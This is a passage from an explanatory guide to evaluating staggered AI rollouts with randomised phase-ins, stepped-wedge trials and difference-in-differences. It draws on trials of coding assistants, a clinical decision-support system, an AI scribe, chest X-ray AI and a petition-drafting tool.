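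Randomising individuals suited the limited supply of licences, but it meant that the median worker in the study had only one close colleague with Copilot. The trial could therefore show little about how a team works when everyone has it. A phase-in that randomised whole departments could have measured that.

Penda Health, a health provider in Kenya, had added an AI system to its patient records to check clinicians' notes and flag possible mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the system in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly chose which of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, would have the AI, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others.

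After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and 24 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for reasons unrelated to the AI, such imbalances distort the raw comparison.

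The trial is best described as inconclusive about patients' health. Its estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, against a failure rate of about 20 per 1,000. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but 13 fewer failures would be a very large improvement. The trial found clear improvements in the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the AI.

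Schools and screening services have also held such lotteries. In *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2021) drew lots among 178 Brazilian public schools to test Letrus, a platform that uses AI to comment on pupils' practice essays. Scores on the essay in the national university entrance exam rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain. Adding human graders made almost no difference.

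*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's ordinary breast-screening service. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference could be due to chance.

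| Trial | Units in the lottery | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, unnamed manufacturer | Teams, with 3,054 developers in total | Phase-in over about six weeks |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | 1,746 developers, some individually and some by team | Parallel, ended early, then open to all |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | 320 developers | Parallel for five months, then open to all |
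| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers | Parallel for up to 24 weeks |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | Parallel for 12 weeks |
| Ferman and colleagues | 178 schools | Parallel |
| Gommers and colleagues | About 106,000 women | Parallel |

The trials at Microsoft and Accenture come close to a phase-in with two groups, since the control groups eventually got the tool. Microsoft told its control group nothing, which avoided anticipation but also gave developers who wanted the tool no reason to wait. They might have waited more patiently if Microsoft had promised them a date at the outset.

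### When the waiting group gets in early

Members of a comparison group sometimes use the system before their turn. The evaluation lead at i.AI describes people in control groups who borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. At Microsoft, a few developers in the control group needed Copilot for their work on related products. In Kenya, a configuration error briefly switched on the AI for some officers who should not have had it, affecting 45 consultations before staff fixed the error.

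Leakage makes the groups more alike, so the measured effect shrinks. Suppose a tool saves its users 10 minutes a day. If 60% of the early group and nobody in the late group use it, the groups differ by 6 minutes on average. If 30% of the late group also find a way in, they differ by only 3, and a study would need about four times as many people to detect the effect equally well. If researchers know how many people in each group used the tool, they can correct for this with the same division that gave the saving for regular users in the trial by Dillon and colleagues:

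$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in average outcome}}{a - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the early group that uses the tool, and $c$ is the share of the late group that does. In the example, 3 / (0.6 − 0.3) gives back the 10 minutes. The formula assumes that the lottery affects people only by changing whether they use the tool. The result applies only to people whose use depended on the lottery, so it doesn't reflect the effect on someone who would have borrowed a laptop anyway.

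The same formula shows that the contrast at Microsoft was weak. In the 29 weeks before the control group got access, an invitation raised output by 3.9%, and the estimated effect of adoption was 22%. Dividing 3.9 by 22 gives $a - c$ as about 0.18, so the average gap in adoption over the whole period was only about 18 percentage points, even though 44% of the invited developers had adopted Copilot by the end.

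People in the late group who got in early are probably its keenest members, so dropping them leaves a late group that is less keen than the early one. At the unnamed manufacturer, Cui and colleagues excluded developers who had used Copilot before their invitation, but these were only 24 of 3,054 people, so excluding them can hardly have changed the result. Excluding people who got in early through the borrowing that i.AI describes might change it.

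Preventing leakage works better than correcting for it, and how easy it is to prevent depends on who controls access. In Andhra Pradesh, only 0.5% of the sampled villages in the late group had switched to smartcards for wages by the final survey, because villagers couldn't use the payment system of a neighbouring subdistrict. Office workers in a late group can much more easily use an AI assistant on a colleague's laptop, and private chatbots are even easier for them to find.

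i.AI suggests two remedies. One is a waitlist, in which everyone gets the tool eventually and some people just wait a little longer. This amounts to a randomised phase-in, and it should make borrowing less tempting, because a person who will get the tool next month has less reason to ask for a colleague's laptop today. It does not make borrowing any harder, though.

The other remedy is to draw lots among teams, so that people with the tool don't sit next to people without it. In the Kenyan trial, officers with and without the AI worked in the same clinics, where they could discuss patients, and 306 consultations involved more than one officer. Drawing lots among clinics would have kept the groups apart, but with only 16 clinics the result would have been even less precise. A ministry with several hundred offices has enough offices to draw lots among them, and it can combine the two remedies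 by giving each waiting office a firm date.

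## Stepped-wedge trials

A ministry with hundreds of offices would probably need more than two start dates, because its trainers can visit only a limited number of offices each month. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers assign units, such as offices, to several waves by lottery and measure all of them from before the first wave starts until after the last wave has started.

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, introduced an AI scribe in this way to 66 doctors and other practitioners over 24 weeks. In the table, 0 marks weeks when the practitioners in a wave wrote their notes as before, and 1 marks weeks when they had the scribe.

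| | Practitioners | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 3 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s form a wedge with one step per wave, which gives the design its name. Reading down a column compares different people over the same weeks. In weeks 7–12, wave 1 had the scribe while waves 2 and 3 did not, so a busy flu season would have affected both groups alike. Only the middle two columns compare people with and without the scribe, since nobody had it in weeks 1–6 and everyone had it in weeks 19–24. Reading along a row compares the same people before and after they got the scribe, so it matters less if one wave has more doctors who dislike paperwork. The usual analysis combines both comparisons.

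The name "stepped wedge" goes back to the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study, which began in 1986. Doctors knew that the hepatitis B vaccine prevented infection, but not whether vaccinating infants would prevent liver cancer decades later. The Gambia could not introduce the vaccine everywhere at once, so its vaccination teams started offering it one after another, in random order, over four years. Babies born in the same month therefore got the vaccine in some areas and not in others, and researchers could follow both groups into adulthood through a cancer registry. The comparison could continue after the rollout because older children stayed unvaccinated when the vaccine reached their area. When an AI tool is rolled out to office staff, by contrast, the comparison ends once the last office gets the tool.

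### Separating the system from the calendar

In a stepped-wedge trial, the system spreads over time, so any other trend can look like its effect. Suppose an AI tool does nothing, but someone keeps simplifying the forms, so every office closes one more case a week in each period than in the period before. In the schedule above, the measurements with the tool come from period 3.33 on average, and those without it from period 1.67. Anyone who compared the average number of cases closed with and without the tool would wrongly conclude that it adds 1.67 cases a week.

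Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials*, proposed the model that became the standard way to avoid this:

$$Y_{ijk} = \beta_j + \alpha_i + \theta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

$Y_{ijk}$ is the outcome of person $k$ in cluster $i$ during period $j$. The period effect $\beta_j$ is the average outcome that the clusters would have in period $j$ without the system, so it includes changes that affect every cluster at once, such as a new form or the time of year. The cluster effect $\alpha_i$ is how far cluster $i$ usually lies above or below that average. $X_{ij}$ is the 0 or 1 from the schedule, so the model adds the treatment effect $\theta$ only when a cluster has the system. The error $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ includes everything else that makes measurements differ.

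In the example of the useless tool, the estimated period effects would rise by one case each period and the estimate of $\theta$ would be zero. Without the period effects, the trend would appear as an effect of the tool. But the model assumes that the trend is the same in every cluster, that the system has its full effect immediately, and that this effect stays constant.

*Stepped-Wedge Designs*, a textbook chapter by Heagerty and Magnus from the National Institutes of Health, says that stepped-wedge trials generally need fewer clusters than parallel ones because each cluster serves as its own control. How much this helps depends on the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. Comparing each office with itself removes most of the noise when offices differ a lot, but little when they hardly differ, and then the columns in which every office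 is in the same condition are wasted. At an intracluster correlation of zero, the schedule above would need 2.25 times as many measurements as a parallel trial to be equally precise.

### An AI scribe in Wisconsin

UW Health had bought licences to use Abridge's scribe in its clinics, whether or not anyone studied it. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, explain that giving it to everyone at once was impractical, and that a stepped wedge guaranteed every participant a licence. The lottery assigned practitioners individually, so each is a cluster of one in the model, measured repeatedly. Practitioners had to be willing to use the scribe, which Afshar and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people who like new technology.

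In a pilot before the trial, 20 practitioners tried the scribe for three and a half months. Staff left the automatic list of diagnoses out of a new note template during the pilot, and the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after they restored the list and retrained users. Without the pilot, this error would probably have occurred during the trial.

The trial began on 10 October 2024. Published accounts differ on when each wave started. A copy of the registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Ambient AI for Provider Well-Being*, gives weeks 7, 13 and 19, as in the table above. NIH Collaboratory's *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by two of the researchers, gives weeks 1, 7 and 13.

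The registry's dates fit the other figures better. Under that schedule, practitioners had the scribe for half of their combined weeks in the trial, compared with three quarters under the other schedule. The slides for Afshar and Baumann's talk, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, give median use as 71% of notes. If that counts only the weeks in which practitioners had access, the scribe should have drafted about 36% of all notes under the registry's schedule and 53% under the other. The actual share was 38%, according to *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, Consultant360's summary of the published paper.

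The trial's two main (co-primary) outcomes were professional fulfilment and burnout, which combines exhaustion at work with disengagement from other people. Both came from surveys that UW Health already used, with scores from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Effect of the scribe | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | −0.44 points | −0.62 to −0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Professional fulfilment | +0.14 points | 0.004 to 0.28 | 0.04 |

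A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the scribe had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But if a trial has two main outcomes and uses that threshold for each, the probability of at least one false alarm could approach 10%. Afshar and Baumann therefore split the 0.05 evenly and required a p-value below 0.025 for each outcome. The result for burnout met this threshold, but the result for fulfilment didn't. Equivalently, the 97.5% confidence interval for fulfilment would run from about −0.02 to 0.30, which includes zero.

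Even so, fulfilment may well have risen a little. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.44 standard deviations, and 0.14 points is only about 0.19 standard deviations, so 66 people were too few to determine whether it rose.

The fall in burnout is large by comparison. NIH Collaboratory describes it as a 20% reduction, apparently in the average score rather than in the number of people who were burnt out. As in the UCLA trial, participants knew whether they had the scribe and rated their own well-being. Those still waiting for it may also have become frustrated, which would make the benefit look larger.

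By chance, the lottery put less contented people in wave 3. Before the trial, their fulfilment averaged 3.08, compared with 3.66 in wave 1 and 3.56 in wave 2. In a parallel trial that surveyed people only at the end, researchers could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of the scribe. In this trial, every practitioner also answered surveys before getting the scribe, so the analysis could allow for the gap. Comparing each person's scores before and after getting the scribe helps a great deal when lasting differences between people explain much of the variation in scores, and the researchers had expected them to explain 65% of it.

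Practitioners with the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours). The estimate hardly changed when the researchers removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations.

The result for work outside clinic hours is much weaker. The first estimate was a saving of half an hour a day, but without the top 3% of observations it fell to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. Afshar and Baumann attribute the outliers to their scaling of each day to eight hours of clinic time. If a doctor saw patients for one hour and then did half an hour of paperwork at home, this method would record four hours of paperwork. UW Health nevertheless told the press that the scribe had cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, though the 22 minutes would have been a safer figure to publish.

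The researchers also used the waiting practitioners to watch for changes in the software, which Abridge could update without notice. Every two weeks they compared recent trends in note-writing time between people with and without the scribe. An update may be the cause if notes start to take longer only for people with the scribe, while a slowdown for everyone is more likely to come from something else in the clinic. According to Consultant360, the software's performance did not drift during the trial.

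After the trial, UW Health increased its licences from 66 to over 600. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of practitioners with a virtual scribe, usually a person who listens in remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and that the cost of this service fell by $4.4 million.

### Chest X-rays in Brazil

In Wisconsin, all 66 participants had to be ready by the same date. That is harder to arrange across a country as large as Brazil. Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo is testing LuAna, an AI system for chest X-rays that it developed with Brazil's Ministry of Health. LuAna is meant for general practitioners who have no radiologist to consult. It highlights suspicious areas on the image and estimates the probability of tuberculosis and of other findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

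da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, describe a batched design with nine cities in three batches and ten periods. Each batch is a small stepped-wedge trial of its own. A separate lottery decides the order in which its cities get LuAna, and the batch can start when its cities are ready. This flexibility was useful, because in November 2025, two months before data collection began, only 3 of the 13 participating centres were ready. Nobody draws lots to decide which cities are ready first, though, so only comparisons within a batch have the full protection of the lottery.

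Specialist radiologists, who see neither the doctors' answers nor the AI's, decide what each X-ray shows. The researchers expect the share of X-rays that doctors read correctly to rise from 67% to 77% with LuAna, and they planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large.

They give greater statistical power as one reason for choosing a stepped wedge. But they assume an intracluster correlation of only 0.001 to 0.003, which means the cities would hardly differ and the design would be little or no more precise than a parallel trial of the same size. The stepped wedge would be valuable if the cities turn out to differ a lot, because it compares each city with itself, and nine cities would then be far too few for a parallel trial.

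In cities that have LuAna, doctors record their own reading of an X-ray before they see the AI's output and decide whether to change their answer. The researchers can compare these two readings of the same X-ray by the same doctor, which is more precise than any comparison between cities. But a doctor who knows the AI will help may take less care over the unaided reading, which would exaggerate the benefit. The stepped-wedge design lets the researchers check for this by comparing the unaided readings with readings from cities that are still waiting for LuAna. The unaided readings may also show whether doctors learn from the AI over time.

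The researchers have frozen the AI model for the whole trial, so they will know which version they tested. They planned to collect data until September 2026, finish the analysis in November and publish by January 2027.

### When the effect grows with use

The standard model assumes a single effect $\theta$, however long a unit has had the system. People usually need time to learn a new tool, and if its effect grows as they learn, the model's estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that two offices would each close 100 cases a week throughout the trial without a new tool. Office A gets the tool in period 2 and office B in period 3, the last period of the trial. The tool adds 1 case a week in an office's first period of use and 3 in its second.

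| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | **101** | **103** |
| Office B | 100 | 100 | **101** |

The tool helped in every period when anyone had it (shown in bold). But a regression with office effects, period effects and one constant tool effect estimates the tool's effect as exactly zero.

To see why, call the effect $e_1$ in the first period of use and $e_2$ in the second. Between periods 1 and 2, office A gets the tool and B does not. A's change minus B's is $e_1$, or 1 case, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, office B gets the tool, and the regression uses A as the comparison because A's status stays the same. But A is still improving, by $e_2 - e_1$, or 2 cases. B's change minus A's is therefore $e_1 - (e_2 - e_1)$, or −1. With this schedule, the regression gives equal weight to the two results:

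$$\hat\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2e_1 - e_2) = 1.5\,e_1 - 0.5\,e_2$$

The later effect has a negative weight, so the estimate falls as the tool's benefit to experienced users grows. With $e_2 = 4$ instead of 3, the estimate would be negative, wrongly implying that the tool does harm. If the effect instead fades from 3 cases to 1, the estimate is 4, which is larger than the true effect at any point.

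In *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2022) worked this out for stepped-wedge trials in general. The constant-effect estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time, which is how long a unit has had the system. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative, and the estimate can have the opposite sign to the true average effect. The size of the error depends on the schedule and on how much the clusters differ. Hussey and Hughes treated the cluster effects as random, which gives more weight to comparisons between clusters in the same period. If clusters differ little, such a model would give an estimate close to $e_1$ in this example, which is positive but still too low.

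Researchers can fix this by estimating a separate effect for each exposure time. In the example, the change between periods 1 and 2 gives $e_1 = 1$. The two offices were level at the start, but A is ahead of B by 2 cases in period 3, so $e_2 = e_1 + 2 = 3$. Researchers can then report the average effect, which is 2, or the effect after the longest use, which is 3.

The correction makes the estimates less precise because it estimates several effects, instead of one, from the same data. In the example, it estimates six quantities from six measurements, so there are no extra measurements to average out errors. It also assumes that B's staff learn as fast as A's. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) describes an alternative that treats the effects at different exposure times as varying randomly around a common average.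 This can help when few units have used the system for long.

Afshar and Baumann checked for such changes in Wisconsin and found no sign that the effects on burnout and fulfilment varied over time, but with waves of about 22 people, the trial could have missed a moderate change. The schedule also limits what the trial can show about long use, because everyone had the scribe by week 19. The trial therefore compares practitioners who had used it for up to 12 weeks with others who had not used it. For the Brazilian trial, da Silva and colleagues plan to include a term for the time since LuAna arrived.

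Updates to an AI product cause a different problem, because they change its effect on a calendar date, however long people have used it. Heagerty and Magnus say that such effects call for similar caution. Suppose that the tool adds 1 case a week in period 2, and that an update at the start of period 3 raises this to 3 for every user. Offices A and B would then both close 103 cases in period 3. The regression returns 1, the effect of the old version. Because both offices close the same number of cases, the regression counts the update's benefit as a general improvement that would have happened anyway. Modelling exposure time also gives 1. The trial could have measured the new version's effect only if some office had still been waiting for the tool when the update arrived.

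### Late sites and uneven recruitment

A stepped-wedge trial depends on many people keeping to a timetable. In *Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, Taylor, McLellan and colleagues reviewed 84 such trials in health care published between late 2018 and early 2021. They found 107 problems connected with the design in 62 of the trials. In one trial, two clusters refused the new treatment and stayed without it to the end. In another, installing a new records system delayed the start at some sites. In a third, some clusters started early to boost recruitment. At least 22 of the 62 teams had problems despite having run a pilot or feasibility study.

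The review gives no comparable count for parallel trials, so it does not show that stepped-wedge trials have problems more often. The total also includes fairly mild problems, such as falling more than 10% short of planned recruitment.

When a site starts late, researchers should still analyse it by the start date the lottery assigned, as in Andhra Pradesh. This makes the measured effect smaller. If one of three equally large offices in a wave starts a full period late, the average effect for that wave in that period shrinks by a third.

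Uneven recruitment can do more damage because it can bias the result in either direction. Staff usually know whether their site has the system yet, and this may influence whom they enrol. Heagerty and Magnus describe a trial of a care programme for injured patients with symptoms of post-traumatic stress at 25 American trauma centres. Patients who enrolled after their centre had started the programme had more severe symptoms than those who enrolled before, so a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. The trial also had to pause for regulatory reasons in its final period, when every centre had the programme, so the pause affected only the programme group, whereas in a parallel trial it would have affected both groups.

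An AI trial can avoid most of this by taking outcomes from records that cover everyone, such as all the cases an office closes. The risk remains where staff choose the cases, as in Brazil, where doctors upload the X-rays themselves. If they upload harder ones once LuAna is available, they will make more mistakes because the X-rays are harder, not because of LuAna.

Heagerty and Magnus conclude that researchers should avoid stepped wedges when another rigorous design is feasible and would answer the question. For an AI rollout that will happen in waves anyway, the alternative is often no comparison group, in which case a stepped wedge is worth using. An organisation that can make half its units wait until the end of the study would usually do better with a two-group phase-in, which is easier to run and analyse.

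### Measuring less

The full design requires measuring every unit in every period. That costs little if the outcome is already in a database, but repeated surveys or expert reviews are expensive, and people tire of them. Researchers can instead use an incomplete design, which skips some of the measurements. Taylor and colleagues found that 14 of their 84 trials did this, for example by leaving out a transition period while a site was introducing the treatment.

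Researchers can save more by measuring each unit only around the time it switches, an approach known as a staircase design. Here is a version for three waves and four periods, with a dash where nobody measures anything:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Wave 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Wave 3 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

This design needs 7 measurements instead of 12. Wave 2 is the comparison for wave 1 between periods 1 and 2, and wave 3 is the comparison for wave 2 between periods 2 and 3. No measurements are taken in period 4 because everyone has the system by then. The negative weights disappear because no wave that is still learning the system is used as a comparison.

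With only these 7 measurements, the trial can estimate the effect only in the first period of use. Measuring wave 1 again in period 3 would also give the effect in the second period of use, provided that the analysis estimates the two effects separately.

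## Staggered rollouts without randomisation

Many organisations introduce AI systems in stages without randomising the order. For example, managers pick whom to train first, a company launches in one country before another, or employees start whenever they like. Researchers can still compare people who have the system with people who don't have it yet. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in outcomes among those who got the system and subtracts the change over the same period among those who did not.

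### The parallel-trends assumption

This subtraction gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount, on average, without the system. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, state it in roughly this form:

$$E[Y_t(0)-Y_{t-1}(0)\mid G=g] \;=\; E[Y_t(0)-Y_{t-1}(0)\mid C]$$

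Here $Y_t(0)$ is the outcome in period $t$ without the system, $G=g$ marks the units that get the system in period $g$, and $C$ marks the comparison group. The equation has to hold in every period from $g$ onwards. Any gap between its two sides becomes bias in the estimate.

Permanent differences between offices do not bias the estimate. If keen offices always close 6 more cases a week than the rest, the analyst removes that difference by subtracting each office's earlier figures. But keen offices often make other improvements too. Suppose they also simplify their forms, and would have gained 5 cases a week without the tool while other offices gained 2. If the tool adds 4 more, keen offices gain 9, and subtracting the other offices' 2 gives an estimated effect of 7 instead of 4.

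Differences in staffing can cause a similar problem. Better-staffed offices may start early because they can spare people for training, and they can also handle a surge in applications that overwhelms the others. A surge after the launch would widen their lead even if the tool did nothing. An office may also be improving already, perhaps under a new manager who later asks for the tool. If head office instead gives the tool first to offices that are getting worse, the tool will look less useful than it is.

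Whether trends are parallel can depend on the units. If offices that get the tool early close 200 cases and later ones close 100, and both numbers would grow by 10% without the tool, the trends are parallel in percentages but not in cases. An analyst who compares the changes in case counts would wrongly credit the tool with 10 extra cases.

If a lottery sets the starting dates, early and late units have the same expected trend, so researchers don't have to assume it. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random starting dates, difference-in-differences correctly estimates a weighted average of the effects. Without a lottery, researchers have to defend the assumption of a shared trend with whatever they know about how the order came about.

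### Checking for earlier differences

Callaway and Sant'Anna call the parallel-trends assumption "fundamentally untestable". Researchers can only check whether the groups moved in parallel before the launch. In a pre-trend check, they plot the gap between the groups in each earlier period and look for drift. In a placebo-date check, they pretend the system arrived earlier, say by six months, and repeat the analysis on the data from before the real launch. If they find an "effect" before anyone had the system, the groups were already diverging. Both checks usually draw on the same earlier data, so passing both is not much more reassuring than passing one.

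Checking pre-trends is useful even when the check fails. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to American states that raised their minimum wage at different dates between 2001 and 2007, and estimated that the increases reduced teenage employment. But the pre-trends did not match, even after they adjusted for differences in recorded characteristics, so they told readers to treat the result with care.

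Passing a pre-trend check is weaker evidence than failing one. No check on earlier data can detect the effect of a new manager who arrives in the same month as the tool. The checks also miss many of the slow drifts they are supposed to catch. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that in simulations with a sample of 1,000, a standard test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. In another simulation, the system had no effect, but there was a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. Without a pre-trend check, 72% of the simulated studies found a significant effect. Among those that passed the check, 25% still did, when the rate should have been 5%.

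When there really is a drift, studies that pass the check for one can have larger errors than the average study, as *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows. Suppose the early offices' lead would grow from 6 cases to 8 to 10 over three periods, and in the third they get a tool that has no effect. The analyst would normally see the drift and estimate an effect of 2. But if a bad week lowers the middle figure to 6, the lead seems to hold steady at 6 and then jump to 10. The study passes the check, and the analyst estimates an effect of 4.

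*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes that researchers should have to show that any earlier difference in trends was too small to matter, instead of accepting parallel trends unless the data contradict them. This is a better standard, but small studies will often fail it, and it still tests only the trends before the rollout.

### Comparing only with units that are still waiting

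As in a stepped-wedge trial, the standard regression partly compares units that have just received the system with units that already had it, which distorts the result if the effect grows with use. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls these "forbidden comparisons" and develops an estimator that avoids them. Callaway and Sant'Anna have developed another. The example below has two offices, with figures in bold for periods when an office has the tool.

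| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | 102 | **107** | **111** |
| Office B | 90 | 94 | 95 | **99** |

Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of units that started together, in each period since. Ignoring adjustments for recorded traits, the formula is

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1}\mid G=g] \;-\; E[Y_t - Y_{g-1}\mid \text{no system by } t]$$

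$ATT$ is the average treatment effect on the treated, which are the units that have the system. For office A in period 3, it is (107 − 102) − (95 − 94), or 4 cases. Researchers can average these effects by exposure time, by calendar date or by starting group. The comparison group can be the units that never get the system or all units still without it. The second group is larger, so it may give more precise results, as *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out.

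Borusyak and colleagues instead predict the missing outcome. They use only the observations without the tool to estimate each office's usual level and the change common to all offices in each period. Office A was ahead of B by 10 cases and then by 8, so its average lead was 9. B closed 95 cases in period 3, so A would have closed about 104 without the tool. It closed 107, so the effect is about 3. Researchers then average these differences over whichever offices and periods they care about.

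The two answers differ because Callaway and Sant'Anna measure A's progress from period 2 alone, while Borusyak and colleagues measure it from the average of all the earlier periods. If the fall in A's lead was noise, the average is the better baseline. If A was steadily losing ground, both estimates are too low, especially the one based on the average.

Averaging makes the results more precise when trends are parallel. Borusyak and colleagues reanalysed a study of American households that received tax rebates in different weeks. Versions of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave confidence intervals from about 50% longer to more than twice as long as those from averaging. Avoiding forbidden comparisons also lowered the estimated share of the rebate that households spent within a quarter, from 16–23% in the original study to 8–11%. The original estimate was higher because its regression gave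 too much weight to the first week, when spending peaked, and negative weight to some later weeks.

Neither method can estimate an effect in period 4, when every office has the tool. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) makes the same point about rollouts in general. Neither method corrects for the bias that arises if the offices that start early would have improved faster even without the tool.

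### Managers who choose whom to train

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. The comparison group was agents who did not yet have the assistant or never got it.

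Only two people could train the customer-support agents to use the AI assistant. They did so in small sessions, and managers decided when each agent attended. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. But the agents who got it had resolved 2.0 an hour beforehand, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap existed before they had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 24% when they adjust only for location and month, and 15%, or 0.30 problems an hour, when they also adjust for each agent's usual performance and time in the job. Time in the job matters because new agents improve quickly even without the assistant, and when trained agents left, the company gave their places to new ones.

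The 15% would still be too high if managers picked agents who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers predicted each agent's starting date from the date anyone in the same company, office and team first got the assistant. This removes the manager's choice among members of a team. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, so there is no sign that managers' choices inflated the main result. But the two figures are far apart, and teams that started early may have differed in other ways. The estimators that avoid forbidden comparisons gave results close to the original 15%.

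The company had run a small lottery in August 2020, with about 50 agents. The researchers had no information on which agents were in its control group, so they had to compare the winners with everyone else who lacked the assistant. A list of the 25 or so control agents would have preserved the randomised comparison.

A random order for the main rollout would also have been easy to arrange. Training places were scarce and most agents had to wait anyway. Managers spread each team over several sessions to avoid disrupting the service, and could have done this just as well by drawing names within teams. They would have given up only the choice of who went first. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes another company that gave its chat agents an AI assistant in random order during 2021. None of five traits, such as experience and response time, significantly predicted when an agent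 got it. Agents with the assistant replied faster and customers' mood improved more. By the end of the study every agent had the assistant, so the researchers could compare users only with agents who were still waiting.

### A launch country by country

Change.org, a petition website, added a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The United States, Britain and Canada got the full version in October, eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the comparison for those weeks.

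The tool added 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and petitions became more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). Low take-up can't explain why there was no sign of improvement, because Corpus and colleagues estimate that people used the tool for more than half of the petitions written with access to it.

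The analysis covers 279,131 petitions but only four countries. Anything that affected Australia alone in those weeks would look like an effect of the tool, and the confidence interval does not fully allow for this. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others commented. Such an event could easily shift the share of petitions with comments by 2 or 3 points, but is much less likely to explain a sudden increase of about 50% in the length of petitions.

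It is unclear why Change.org made Australia wait. A company might launch a tool first where it expects the tool to do best, or where it is making other improvements. New Zealand and India also had to wait, but their earlier trends did not match those of the launch countries well enough. Australia was chosen for comparison because its trends did match, and as described above, such a match may be partly luck. Still, an analysis using a weighted combination of the waiting countries gave similar results.

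Corpus and colleagues also followed people who wrote two petitions, but this adds little because the odds of a comment were lower for the second petition whether or not its writer had the tool. The odds were 18% lower for people who had the tool for neither petition, 25% lower for those who got it between the two, and 34% lower for those who had it for both.

Change.org may already have had better data from the A/B tests it ran in the launch countries from April to September 2023, when it gave the tool to some users and not to others. The researchers left these months out because they could not tell who had access. If the company assigned users at random and kept the records, sharing them would have let the researchers compare users with and without the tool within each country, with almost no extra work. The tool was still changing during the tests, so ideally the company would have continued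 them for a few weeks with the final version, which would only have delayed the tool for some users.

### Developers who start when they like

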